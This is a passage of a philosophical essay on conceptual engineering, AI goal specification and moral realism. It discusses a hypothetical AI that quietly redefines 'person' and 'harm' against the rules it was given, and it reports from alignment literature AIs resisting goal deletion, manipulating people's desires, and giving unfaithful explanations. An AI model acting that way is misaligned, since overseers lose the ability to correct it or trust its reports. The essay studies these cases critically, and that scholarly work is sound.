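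Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, offer a third description, in which ventilators left a gap in people's concepts and the new concept of brain death filled it without improving the concept of death. They call this adaptation, because the aim was to keep a set of concepts working after technology had disrupted it. That explains why nobody needed the concept before ventilators. But a new label alone would not have been enough. Doctors wanted to be able to say that these patients were dead, because what they could do next depended on whether the familiar word applied. New Jersey lets people with religious objections opt out of brain death, so a patient can be dead in one state and alive in another. No state could similarly exempt people from the fact that water is H2O. A defender of discovery would reply that New Jersey exempts people only from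 a legal status.

### When engineering is also discovery

A claim made for a practical reason can still be true. The Harvard committee wanted organs for transplant, but it could still have been right that its patients were dead. Haslanger later came to think something similar about her own definitions, which she had also written for a practical purpose. Drawing on semantic externalism, she argued that they might describe what people's words for gender and race had referred to all along, even though most speakers would deny it.

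Haslanger's clearest example is "rape". For a long time people did not count a husband forcing sex on his wife as rape. Campaigners with a moral and political purpose changed how people used the word. She also says that people had been wrong about rape when they left those cases out. If so, the campaigners both engineered the word's use and corrected a mistake.

Haslanger distinguishes getting a better grasp of what a concept covers from changing what it covers, but the two can be hard to tell apart, as with "family". If a family is a way of organising domestic life, then people who excluded adoptive families misunderstood their own concept. If the word used to cover only married couples with their biological children, then what it covers has changed. She thinks the concept can survive such a change because it still helps people coordinate domestic life.

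This makes it tempting to describe a concept's role in whatever way suits one's revision. The AI system might say that people have always used "person" to pick out beings with a certain kind of mind, and then present its definition as what they were getting at. The long practice of protecting newborns counts against that description. Haslanger doubts that a practice has a single best interpretation, but she expects a good one to make sense of what people have done.

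Derek Ball, another contributor to the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, argues that a revised definition can be true of a word as people have always used it, with no change of meaning. His evidence comes from how people argued over same-sex marriage. Opponents often said that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If supporters had merely attached a new concept to the word, they could have ignored this as a remark about something else. Instead they felt they had to answer it, for example by pointing out that elderly couples can marry. Ball concludes that the two sides were talking about the same thing.

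In Ball's view, if everyone comes to accept on reasonable grounds that two men can marry, their acceptance helps settle what "marriage" meant from the start. This is a version of the temporal externalism that Jackman defends. If the two sides instead decide that they have been using the word with different meanings, their decision can make that true. If they never agree on either point, Ball's account gives no definite answer.

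His evidence is weaker than he suggests. People choose concepts partly for the purposes they serve, so supporters of same-sex marriage would have had a reason to answer a claim about the purpose of marriage even in a metalinguistic negotiation, where the dispute is over how to use the word. Ball has a better argument from what people say when they change their minds. Someone who comes to accept same-sex marriage usually says "I was wrong about marriage", not "I used to speak differently".

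### The AI's definition of a person as a proposal

If the AI system's definition of "person" is a proposal, people have to judge it by what they use the concept for and how well the new boundary would serve those uses. The fact that people have always called newborns persons does not settle whether they should accept the definition, and neither does the system's careful search for an underlying feature.

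| What people use "person" for | Effect of limiting it to self-aware planners |
|---|---|
| Saying who can make promises, give consent or take the blame | Helps, because these all require some grasp of one's own future. |
| Explaining why death is bad for the one who dies | Helps in part. It captures the loss of plans, but not the loss of a future that a newborn can't yet imagine. |
| Extending concern beyond human beings | Helps, because it admits great apes and possibly some AI systems. |
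| Protecting those who cannot claim protection | Defeats the purpose, because newborns and people with late dementia lose their cover. |
| Giving people security about their own future | Defeats the purpose, because anyone may develop dementia. |
| Letting carers see at once whom a rule covers | Defeats the purpose, because self-awareness is hard to test for and can fade gradually. |

Protection matters most in a rule against harming persons. The people the system excludes are among those who need the rule most, since they can't argue, complain or leave. Newborns and people with late dementia can be in pain or afraid, and hurting them matters for that reason whether or not they have plans. The system might reply that it was looking for the feature that explains why harming persons matters, but having plans doesn't explain why it matters in these cases.

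The system has found a useful distinction, but "person" is the wrong word for it. The purposes of the new boundary can be met without removing anyone's protection. People already use other concepts, such as "competent adult," to handle consent and blame, so a newborn can be a person without being able to sign a contract. Those who want to protect apes can add them to the rule and keep newborns in it.

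The brain-death case is a weak precedent for excluding people, even though the Harvard committee also moved a group of patients out of the class that doctors must keep alive. If the committee's tests are accurate, those patients will never again feel or want anything, which is plainly untrue of newborns and of many people with late dementia. The committee also took more care to avoid mistakes, asking for repeated tests and a second physician's opinion and keeping transplant doctors out of the decision.

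One weakness of judging a concept by its purposes is that the purposes can be bad. A hospital short of beds, for example, might find it convenient not to count people with dementia as persons. Haslanger therefore speaks of legitimate purposes, but deciding which purposes are legitimate takes moral judgment, and people may disagree about that as much as they did about the concept. Shamik Dasgupta has raised a more general problem about how to choose between standards of evaluation. The difficulty is manageable in this case because almost everyone accepts that protecting helpless people is a legitimate aim.

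The harm revision is stronger as a proposal to change the concept. Counting the contented phone buyer as harmed would protect people whose desires a company has shaped so thoroughly that they no longer object. But it could also make "harm" too broad to be useful if ordinary advertising and teaching began to count. The system could limit the proposal to cases where shaping someone's desires benefits someone else while leaving the person worse off, or it could suggest a separate rule against manipulation.

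### Applying a proposal without saying so

A new definition is only a proposal if other people can consider it. The Harvard committee published its tests and its reasons, so Truog could attack the argument, McMath's family could contest the diagnosis, and New Jersey could make an exception. If the AI system applies its own definition without telling anyone, it has made the decision for other people. Suppose it works for a hospital and records that a new schedule harms no persons. The manager who reads this will assume that the schedule is safe for newborns, when the system never considered them.

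Keeping the familiar word makes this worse. Carnap gave the zoologists' concept a different name. Cappelen gives good reasons for keeping an old word when its meaning changes, but they hold only if people can find out about the change. Here, readers would still find the word "person" reassuring after it had stopped covering some of the people they had in mind.

The system would be at fault for not disclosing its revision of a concept even if the new concept were better. On Ball's account, a revised definition becomes true of what people meant only if they accept it on reasonable grounds, and they can't do that if they have never heard of it. On Haslanger's account, people use shared concepts to coordinate, and coordination fails when one party sorts cases differently without telling the others. Cappelen's doubts about control may also apply less to a widely used AI system than to a philosopher,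 because such a system could gradually change the way many people use a word without anyone evaluating the change.

If the system thinks it has a better concept, it can say so, give its reasons, and list the cases whose outcomes would change. Meanwhile, it should keep protecting everyone the existing rule covers. It could also start taking more care with apes, as long as it says so. The people who wrote the rule can reverse that choice later, but they may not be able to undo an injury to a newborn.

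## From 2001: proposals for AI goals that survive a change of concepts

A system that reports a revised concept and waits for people to consider it needs a goal that gives it some reason to wait. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a design for such goals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He considers an AI that takes its goals to be correct by definition. If it has three goals and its programmers try to delete one, it predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it stops them and only two if they succeed, so stopping them is better by its current goals.

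Telling the AI to keep its programmers satisfied doesn't help. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, it offers to rewire his brain so that he no longer minds. The shopping app does something similar on a small scale. The phone buyer is content with the scheme partly because it has changed what he wants.

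### A goal as a hypothesis

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its stated goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself. He called this external reference semantics. He used the word "Friendliness" for what the AI should aim at, and compared three ways for an AI to think about that goal:

1. "Achieve whatever my concept of Friendliness contains." The AI could replace the contents with something easier and count that as success.
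2. "Achieve this description." The AI would have no reason to replace the description, but it would also resist any improvement the programmers tried to make.
3. "Achieve the thing that this description approximates." The AI would gain nothing by tampering with the description, and it would accept corrections as information.

Under the third approach, if a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. The AI can improve its chances by finding out where the description is wrong. That gives it a reason to ask the programmers questions and not to silence them.

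Yudkowsky also worked out how much weight an AI should give to what its programmers say. Suppose an AI thinks that an action has a 90% chance of being Friendly. If the action is Friendly, it expects the programmers to say so 80% of the time and almost never to object. If the action is not Friendly, it expects them to object 90% of the time and to approve by mistake 1% of the time. An objection then makes the AI 99.9% sure that the action is not Friendly. Silence raises its confidence that the action is Friendly to about 95%, because it expects the programmers to comment more often on unFriendly actions than on Friendly ones.

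In the harm example, suppose the system is 90% sure that the app's scheme is harmful, and the manager says the scheme is fine. With the same figures, the system's confidence that it is harmful should fall to about 10%. But the company profits from the scheme, and if the system thinks the manager would therefore approve a harmful scheme 60% of the time, its confidence should fall only to about 87%. Whether the system defers depends mostly on how reliable it thinks the manager is.

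At first an AI has only the programmers' word that they are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular. He pointed out that if the AI has an independent reason to doubt the programmers, they can't remove it by repeating the assurance, because unreliable programmers would say the same thing. He advised programmers never to lie to an AI or overstate their confidence.

External reference semantics lets an AI recover when programmers describe its goal badly and later notice the mistake, but it helps less when they keep believing something false.

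### When the programmers themselves are wrong

For that case Yudkowsky proposed that the AI also learn the causes of people's moral judgments, which he called shapers. One shaper is the belief that people are morally equal. A deeper one is the tendency to demand a reason whenever someone proposes to treat one person differently from the rest. If a programmer bases a moral judgment on a sound principle and a factual mistake, the AI can keep the principle, correct the mistake and reach a different judgment. For example, a programmer might say that the rule need not protect apes because it exists to prevent suffering and apes do not suffer. An AI that knew this reason, and knew that apes do suffer, could conclude that the rule should protect them.

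People often can't give all their reasons, so Yudkowsky added anchors. An anchor marks something that people judge good or bad without being sure they know why. If the stated argument for a prohibition fails, the AI keeps the prohibition, considers that there may be a good reason nobody has told it, and looks for one. The system in the person example should have treated people's insistence on protecting newborns as evidence that its definition, which left them out, had missed something.

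Shapers and anchors together let an AI recover from errors in the programmers' moral reasoning. For errors in the AI's design, Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics, in which the AI regards itself as the product of what people were trying to build. A bug or a burst of radiation can make the result differ from what they intended, as a slip of the finger turns "friendly" into "frqendly", and the AI should repair the damage. If the programmers decided that this whole theory of goals was a mistake, the AI would ideally rewrite itself as they should have written it.

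The theory relies on a rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Yudkowsky saw that applying the rule strictly would invalidate everything, including the rule itself, because the causes of any human purpose go back through evolution to a time when nothing had a purpose. He suggested that the AI instead use its moral views as a whole to judge each part of them, as human philosophers do, and he called this conclusion very tentative. A system with bad enough starting views might approve of itself by this method. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would lack the human habit of rationalising, but he was assuming this about machines that nobody had yet built.

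### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a different goal for AI, based on what he calls volition. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition is to get box B. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

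Yudkowsky realised that such predictions could go badly wrong, and suggested three warning signs. A person's volition may be hard to predict, it may contradict itself, or it may be so distant from the person's present views that nobody could easily explain it to them. He also thought the AI should need much stronger grounds for pushing people into something than for warning them against it. For example, if there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI may have good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make everyone eat more of them.

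Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or veto it. The veto could prevent a disaster, but it could also block a moral correction, because even a good outcome might horrify the judge. Most Americans in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, and Yudkowsky thought that even many abolitionists might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to such marriages.

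In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what the word "right" stands for. He describes an AI whose programmer tells it, "Do what I want." The AI scores 20 points if the programmer weakly wants something and gets 20 units of it, and 60 points if he strongly wants something else and gets 30 units of that. If what the programmer wants now is hard to get, the AI does better by making him strongly want something easy to get, such as iron atoms.

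Yudkowsky compares this AI to an odd calculator. When someone presses "2 + 3", an ordinary calculator computes 2 plus 3. The odd one computes what it will display when someone presses "2 + 3", so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks that people who wonder what is right are like the ordinary calculator, because they are asking a fixed question. That question covers how to keep people from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, how people can have more control over their lives, and perhaps a thousand other things, and nobody can write it all down. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he adds that it includes the moral arguments that would persuade us if we heard them. Our present values therefore only approximate the answer, and people who once approved of slavery could be mistaken by a standard they already had.

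Philosophers have compared this view to Kripke's account of rigid names, though Yudkowsky has said he doesn't see it that way. The comparison helps explain why murder would still not be "right" in our present sense of the word if an AI made everyone love it, just as XYZ would not become water if people started drinking it. The view also has a drawback that his 2001 design avoided by leaving open whether there is a morality independent of human minds, which an AI might discover. If "right" instead names a question that humans ask, a mind built around a different question isn't mistaken about what is right. The people of Moral Twin Earth might not disagree with us. Some readers of the 2008 essay called the view relativism.

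Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky which question the word refers to. He imagined Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure but would care about everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes her openness to those arguments, so what she should do may well be to promote everyone's pleasure. In his view, a change in her values is progress if it comes from something already in her starting point, but harms her if it comes from a force she didn't want. Yudkowsky conceded that people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they heard good arguments. He would have an AI examine many orders and look for what the resulting values have in common, which may not be much.

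### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

These proposals specify what an AI should care about, but not how to carry a goal from one model of the world to another. In 2011, Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* presented a method for doing this in very simple models. An agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when its goal depends on terms that its new model of the world no longer contains. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

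Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor reports, because the possible reports stay the same. De Blanc rejects this option. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a sensor report or reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action *x*, and the model moves to a new state. A table T*ˣ* gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. The agent then observes something, and another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's goal assigns a value to every state in the old model, but not to the states in the new one.

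The method looks for a map, φ, that matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc requires the map to depend on how the models work rather than on the labels of their states. If the two models have identical structures, the map should match them exactly.

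To find φ, the method also needs a map in the opposite direction, here called ψ. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old model, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A computer program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch:

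> Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over the columns of each table. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms, but the accompanying text describes them as they appear here.)

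De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The program ran ten times from random maps and found several solutions that no small change would improve. The table shows the best one. Its last column shows what the same map would do with a different goal, standing in the third of the four old places.

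| New place | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives because the agent can recognise the right end in both models. The other goal, standing in old place 3, is harder to translate. The map gives new place 4 full value and the middle place about half, but whether that is correct depends on why the agent had this goal. Only new place 4 is correct if the agent wanted to be one step from the right end, but the middle place is best if it wanted to stay away from both ends. The method cannot take these reasons into account because it compares only what the models predict.

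De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method doesn't cover agents that get new sensors, models that divide time differently, or models with continuous quantities. De Blanc also leaves open how people reinterpret their values when they learn that the world is not as they thought. The paper suggests that the answer might help people build AI systems that serve human values.

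### Heat, chili peppers and fire

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, asks why our values should survive a new theory at all. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and wanted the world to be warm, whether or not anyone felt it. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people might despair, because the world apparently contains only particles and no real warmth. The article recommends that they keep valuing warmth and accept that it consists of moving particles. Its default rule is that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should feel about the parts as we felt about the whole. Arbital calls this rescuing the utility function, where a utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a value.

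The rescue is easy here because particle motion explains nearly everything people knew about heat, including why it melts ice and why it flows from hot things to cold ones. Arbital's harder case is a community that values both the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as "warmth". The community then learns that a fire heats what is near it, while a chili contains a chemical that triggers the nerves that detect heat. It could keep valuing both, as people kept the word "jade" for two minerals. It could decide that only fires had ever given it what it wanted. It could also conclude that it had valued the sensation, in which case the chili counts as much as the fire.

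Each of these options is consistent, so the community can't choose between them just by trying to be coherent. Arbital makes the same point about giving up on warmth altogether. Someone who has lost all interest in warmth is as consistent as someone who values moving particles, and neither has any reason to become like the other. The argument for a rescue has to appeal to what seems sensible to people who are still confused. This is a reasonable way to persuade them, but it doesn't show that the rescued value is what they had in mind all along.

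Arbital offers some help in choosing, through the example of caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Someone who believed in caloric might have concluded that it was what made warmth valuable. When caloric turned out not to exist, that person could have looked for the nearest real fluid or transferred the value to electricity, but it would have been more sensible to return to the original feeling about warmth and start again from the correct theory. Arbital suggests treating a moral theory the same way if it depends on a factual mistake.

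But going back can also throw away something good. Arbital notes that Christian beliefs about souls helped produce opposition to slavery. If those beliefs are false, someone who discarded every moral view that depended on them might lose the conviction that all people have rights. Few people would accept that as a correction, even if every factual step were sound.

### Valuing things that don't exist

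In the chili example there are two candidates for what people valued. Sometimes there are none, as when an AI works for someone who cares about ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains that the AI can't properly pursue this goal with either model of the world, because the person's model is wrong about what exists and the AI's own model contains nothing the goal could refer to.

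Wentworth thinks this is an extreme form of a general difficulty. People care about things they infer from what they see, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than the images on their retinas. An AI that learns only from what people notice can therefore go badly wrong. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news of mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. An AI that judged harm by complaints could make a similar mistake about the app's users.

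Many concepts refer to something that another mind could recognise. An alien could work out what we mean by "tree", because examining one tree tells you a lot about other trees. Wentworth wants a method for deciding whether a concept refers to anything in the world and, if so, what. Boyd's theory gives a similar reason to think that "harm" might refer to a real pattern, but the method Wentworth wants doesn't exist yet.

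When a concept refers to nothing real, people still have to decide what to do with the values attached to it. Someone whose whole way of life rests on pleasing the spirits of ancestors might stop believing in spirits. They could then give up the values that depended on the belief, keep them for other reasons, or go on honouring their ancestors in a more symbolic way, and no fact about spirits determines which they should choose.

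In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo (2022) asks what makes one such change more reasonable than another. Some limit is needed, because otherwise a person could pretend the old theory was still true and carry on as before. Ngo thinks most people would see something irrational in saying that souls are a meaningless idea but that people's souls still matter. Ngo then asks whether reasonable changes bring people's values closer together as their understanding of the world improves.

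One of Ngo's examples suggests that a change of concepts might bring people's values closer together. An egoist who cares only about their own future may come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The egoist then has reason to care about people who are only partly the same person as them, which brings their values a little closer to those of someone who cares about everybody. In another example, a change of concepts leads two people with the same values to disagree about what to do. Both strongly oppose coercion, and both come to think of the mind as made up of many parts with different aims, but only one of them decides that forcing yourself to do your duty is a kind of coercion.

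Ngo proposes to settle what counts as reasonable in the same way, by asking whether people's standards of rationality would converge as their understanding improved. If they would, the resulting standard can serve as the test; otherwise, Ngo says, "anything goes". Ngo is more hopeful about standards of rationality than about moral values, but doubts that even those standards will ever be complete. This approach lets people investigate the question case by case, but nobody has yet traced enough cases to say how often values converge.

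### When the AI changes the world its goal describes

In the cases so far, the world stayed the same while the model of it improved. In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in 2025), Spizzirri argues that a fixed statement of values will also fail because AI systems change the world that people wrote it for. Suppose developers train a system to value transparency, by which they mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Spizzirri says that the concept has then split into clear explanation and faithful explanation, and that the original statement doesn't specify which one the system should pursue because the distinction didn't exist when people wrote it.

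The example shows that the developers' test for transparency has stopped working, but it shows less clearly that the concept has split. A politician who gives a clear but false account of why he voted for a law has never counted as transparent. If people always meant faithful explanation by "transparency", a system that began to insist on it would be making a correction.

Another of Spizzirri's examples resembles the phone buyer's case. An assistant that is supposed to get users' consent builds an emotional bond with them, because trusting users are easier to help. The users then agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri describes this as a new ethical category, but this problem isn't entirely new either, since courts have long set aside some agreements that one person obtained by abusing another's trust.

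Spizzirri does not object to written values, and thinks fixed ones are often good enough for narrow tools. The problem arises when a more independent system's statement of values stops responding to what happens in the world. But a statement that keeps responding can also fail. If the shopping app's system keeps updating its concept of harm from what users say and choose, it will detect less harm as the app gets better at shaping their desires. Yudkowsky's "Do what I want" has the same problem. Spizzirri says it remains to be seen whether anyone can build a system that keeps learning values safely.

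One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggested defining people's values as they were before the AI started running, so that the AI could gain nothing by changing what people want. But this definition would also preserve people's mistakes, and an AI switched on in 1800 might have gone on defending slavery. Yudkowsky's own view tries to prevent both manipulation and the preservation of mistakes by keeping the moral question fixed while letting good arguments change the answer, which works only if the AI can tell a good argument from pressure.

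### Which proposals could call the harm revision a correction

Several of these proposals could count the system's new use of "harm" as a correction, but they would test it in different ways.

| Proposal | The harm revision is a correction if |
|---|---|
| Goal as a hypothesis | the people who wrote the rule, once they understand the phone buyer's case, say that they meant it to cover such cases. |
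| Shapers | the reasons people give for counting fraud and betrayal as harm also apply to the phone buyer, once nobody is relying on a false belief about him. |
| Extrapolated volition | people who fully understood what the app does would agree that it harms its users. |
| "Right" as a fixed question | good arguments lead to that conclusion from the values people had before the app changed them. |
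| De Blanc's method | users like the phone buyer match the harmed people in the system's old model better than the unharmed ones. |
| Rescuing the utility function | what people cared about in avoiding harm turns out to consist of something that the app damages. |

The case for the revision is strongest on the fixed-question view, because that view counts an unwanted change to a person's values as a harm in itself. The phone buyer doesn't object now, but the app helped to produce that attitude, so a better test is whether he would have agreed beforehand if he had known how the app would change him. Some people would agree to such a change, just as someone may take up running because they expect to grow to love it. If the buyer would have agreed for a similar reason, the system is misapplying the word in his case.

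Extrapolated volition gives the system less freedom than it may seem to. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, and should defer to the friend if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allowed an AI to go further, but he wanted it to be more reluctant to push people towards something than to hold back. This approach gives the system a better case for declining to extend the scheme than for trying to make the buyer stop wanting phones.

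De Blanc's method would probably count against the revision at first, because the phone buyer shows none of the usual signs of harm. But the method also compares what happens next, so evidence about how users like him fare later could change the result. If two translations fitted equally well, the system's choice between them would settle a boundary that had been open.

None of the tests gives much support to the new definition of "person". The people who wrote the rule would say they meant to protect newborns, and an anchor would require the system to keep protecting them while it looked for the reason. Yudkowsky himself discussed infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. He worried that an AI that worked out each infant's wishes separately might prevent the infant from growing into an ordinary human being. He therefore proposed starting with the combined wishes of everyone now alive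 and letting them decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

That proposal fixes who counts at the start, before the AI has worked out what anyone wants. A system that had already redefined "person" might consult only self-aware beings who can plan. Even then it would probably have to protect newborns and people with dementia, because most of the beings it consulted would love a newborn or someone with dementia, or expect to. Apes would be protected only if enough of those beings cared about them.

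## From 2012: whether reality favours one set of moral concepts

Even if "right" names a question that humans ask, as Yudkowsky proposed, that doesn't show that it is the question to act on. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks whether anything could show that it is. His puzzle is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will know what to do once they know what their moral words refer to.

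### A community with another "ought"

Eklund imagines a community whose language is almost like English. Its members use "good", "right" and "ought" to decide what to do, as English speakers do, but their words apply to different things. He marks their words with an asterisk, so they try to do what they ought* to do. He has in mind the most general use of these words, after everything has been weighed up. A person can sensibly say, "I know I morally ought to keep this promise, but ought I really to?", and Eklund means the second "ought".

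Suppose that our "ought" forbids sacrificing an innocent child for the greater good, while another community's counterpart, "ought*", depends only on consequences. They are about to sacrifice a child, and we tell them that they ought not to. They agree, but point out that they ought* to. We say that what they ought* to do isn't what they really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what we ought to do isn't what we really ought* to do. All their replies are true. But as the child dies, Eklund writes, "we may still feel that there is something there that they missed."

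Horgan and Timmons used a similar pair of communities, but they relied on the intuition that the two sides disagree. Eklund's argument works without that intuition. If his community is impossible, Boyd's theory is false, because it allows for such communities. If the community is possible, Boyd's theory may be true, but then knowing what "right" refers to doesn't settle whether to be guided by our word or theirs. Frank Jackson's theory has the same difficulty. On his view, moral words refer to whatever fits a community's most firmly held moral beliefs, once its members have removed the inconsistencies. Two communities could start with different beliefs, make each set consistent, and end up with moral words that refer to different things.

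Hare called such a result relativism, but Eklund thinks the label is misleading. A British person can point at a plate and say "those are chips", an American can point at the same plate and say "those aren't chips", and both can be right. Nobody concludes from this that truth is relative. The two communities are in the same position, except that a child's life depends on which word people follow.

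### What it would mean for reality to take sides

Many realists believe that reality itself favours some ways of acting and valuing over others. Eklund named this position ardent realism in his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he contrasts it with "mere" realism, which holds only that some moral sentences are true whatever anyone thinks. A mere realist can accept facts about what we ought to do and equally objective facts about what we ought* to do, without holding that reality favours either concept.

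McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, illustrates the difference with an oracle. The oracle tells you that there are normative facts independent of anyone's mind, and that nearly all your normative beliefs are true because of them. You could still worry, because the oracle hasn't ruled out another community whose beliefs about what is good* are just as accurate. Its members can match any criticism you make of them in your terms with a criticism of you in theirs. McPherson calls this an alarming symmetry.

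To break the symmetry, the ardent realist needs a standard of evaluation that reality favours independently of anyone's attitudes. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta calls this a normative joint, after the old comparison between good classification and carving an animal at its joints.

It is hard to say what this favouring would consist in, and Eklund presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a concept is privileged when people ought to use it, the other community can say that its own concept is privileged*, because people ought* to use it. If being privileged is instead a descriptive feature, such as marking a more natural grouping, it is unclear why anyone deciding how to act should care about it.

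Eklund illustrates the problem with naturalness by describing two communities that apply "tasty" to different things. One likes exactly the food and drink that contain enough of a certain chemical, so its word marks a more natural grouping than the other community's. Nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. The same problem affects reference magnetism as an answer to this puzzle. A very natural property might attract both communities' uses of "right", but its naturalness alone would not give anyone a reason to act on it.

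### Dasgupta's argument about a computer called Hal

In a 2020 draft, Dasgupta applied this kind of puzzle to the ethics of AI. He has since set the draft aside, but he used much of it in his defence of what he calls practical nihilism, the view that no answers about what to do, who to be or what to value are right or wrong.

One of his examples is a computer called Hal. People want to know whether Hal has moral status, which means roughly that its interests count for their own sake. Dasgupta introduces a rival standard, "shmoral status". Suppose that moral status requires the ability to feel, that shmoral status requires only the ability to plan, and that Hal plans but feels nothing. Hal then has shmoral status but not moral status. Everyone could accept both facts and still not know whether it is all right to switch Hal off.

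Dasgupta's argument has three premises:

1. The ethics of AI has to ask which standards to use, as well as what each standard implies.
2. If there are no normative joints, all standards are on a par.
3. There are no normative joints.

He concludes that questions in the ethics of AI have no right or wrong answers.

Dasgupta thinks a moral realist can't resolve this by appealing to objective facts about moral status. He compares the case to the offside rule in football. Once the rule is in place, it is a fact that a player was offside, and a referee who misses it has made a mistake. But there are also facts about who would have been offside under a different rule, and neither set of facts determines which rule to play by. Similarly, if a realist proved that Hal lacks moral status, it would still be true that Hal has shmoral status.

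Football authorities have reasons for changing the offside rule; they might want more goals, for example. But whether more goals make a better game depends on the standard for judging games, and someone who loves good defending may have a different one. Conceptual engineers who chose between moral status and shmoral status according to their purposes would face the same difficulty wherever people's purposes differed.

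### Whether "which standard shall I use?" is a clear question

Dasgupta's first premise requires that a question remain after we know what every standard implies. One objection is that nobody can state that question. If "Which standard should I use?" contains our own "should", the answer looks trivial, because what we should do is whatever falls under "should" as we use it. If it contains the other community's "should*", the answer favours their standard just as trivially. If we remove every such word, we seem to be asking about something else.

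Eklund says his own view may be that there are the facts about what we ought to do and the facts about what we ought* to do, and no further question. He also mentions the option of insisting that there is a real further question that no language can express, but he finds it rather desperate.

In 2012 Eklund distinguished two attitudes that someone who gives up the question might take. A complacent person still treats what they ought to do as just as important as before. A person with a deflationary attitude concludes that it was never as important as it seemed, because the other community can reassure itself in the same way. Eklund finds the deflationary attitude clearly more reasonable. He is right if the complacent person still claims that reality favours their moral concepts. Someone who drops that claim but cares about the child as much as ever is harder to fault.

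Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, argues that asking what to do is different from asking what one ought to do all things considered, though most writers assume the two questions are the same. On the kind of view that Eklund attributes to Risberg and to Justin Clarke-Doane, the question of what to do calls for a decision, not a belief. A person who knows that they ought to do one thing and ought* to do another still has to decide which to do.

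This preserves a modest form of the first premise. A company that writes a rule for an AI system must choose some standard, whether or not there is a fact about which one is best. But this also makes Dasgupta's conclusion less dramatic. Decisions aren't true or false, so if choosing a standard is a decision, it doesn't have a correct answer the way a sum does. People can still make the decision carefully or carelessly by standards they accept.

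### Standards that matter because people care

The second premise holds that without normative joints, all standards are on a par. Some philosophers think people's attitudes can give some standards a special status even without such joints. On this view, if you care about newborns, you have a special reason to follow a standard that protects them.

Dasgupta can reply that the other community's attitudes give its standard the same claim on its own members, so the two communities remain symmetrical. This reply succeeds against anyone who wants reality to favour one standard. It is less effective against someone who only wants to know how to live, because that person is not neutral between the communities.

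The phrase "on a par" also covers two claims. It may mean only that reality contains no ranking of the standards. The premise is then true more or less by definition, but people remain free to rank them. Or it may mean that nobody has any reason to prefer one standard to another. By our standard that is false, since we have strong reasons to prefer a standard that condemns sacrificing the child. The other community has reasons* to prefer its own. If there is no neutral standard, nobody can use one to declare either a winner or a tie. So Dasgupta's premises support the claim that no answer about Hal is backed by anything beyond everyone's standards, but they don't support treating all answers as equally good.

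Appealing to attitudes would help less if an AI system had attitudes of its own. Suppose the system in the person example had come to care only about self-aware planners. On this view, the system and people would each be bound by their own standards, and they could seriously conflict without either having made a mistake.

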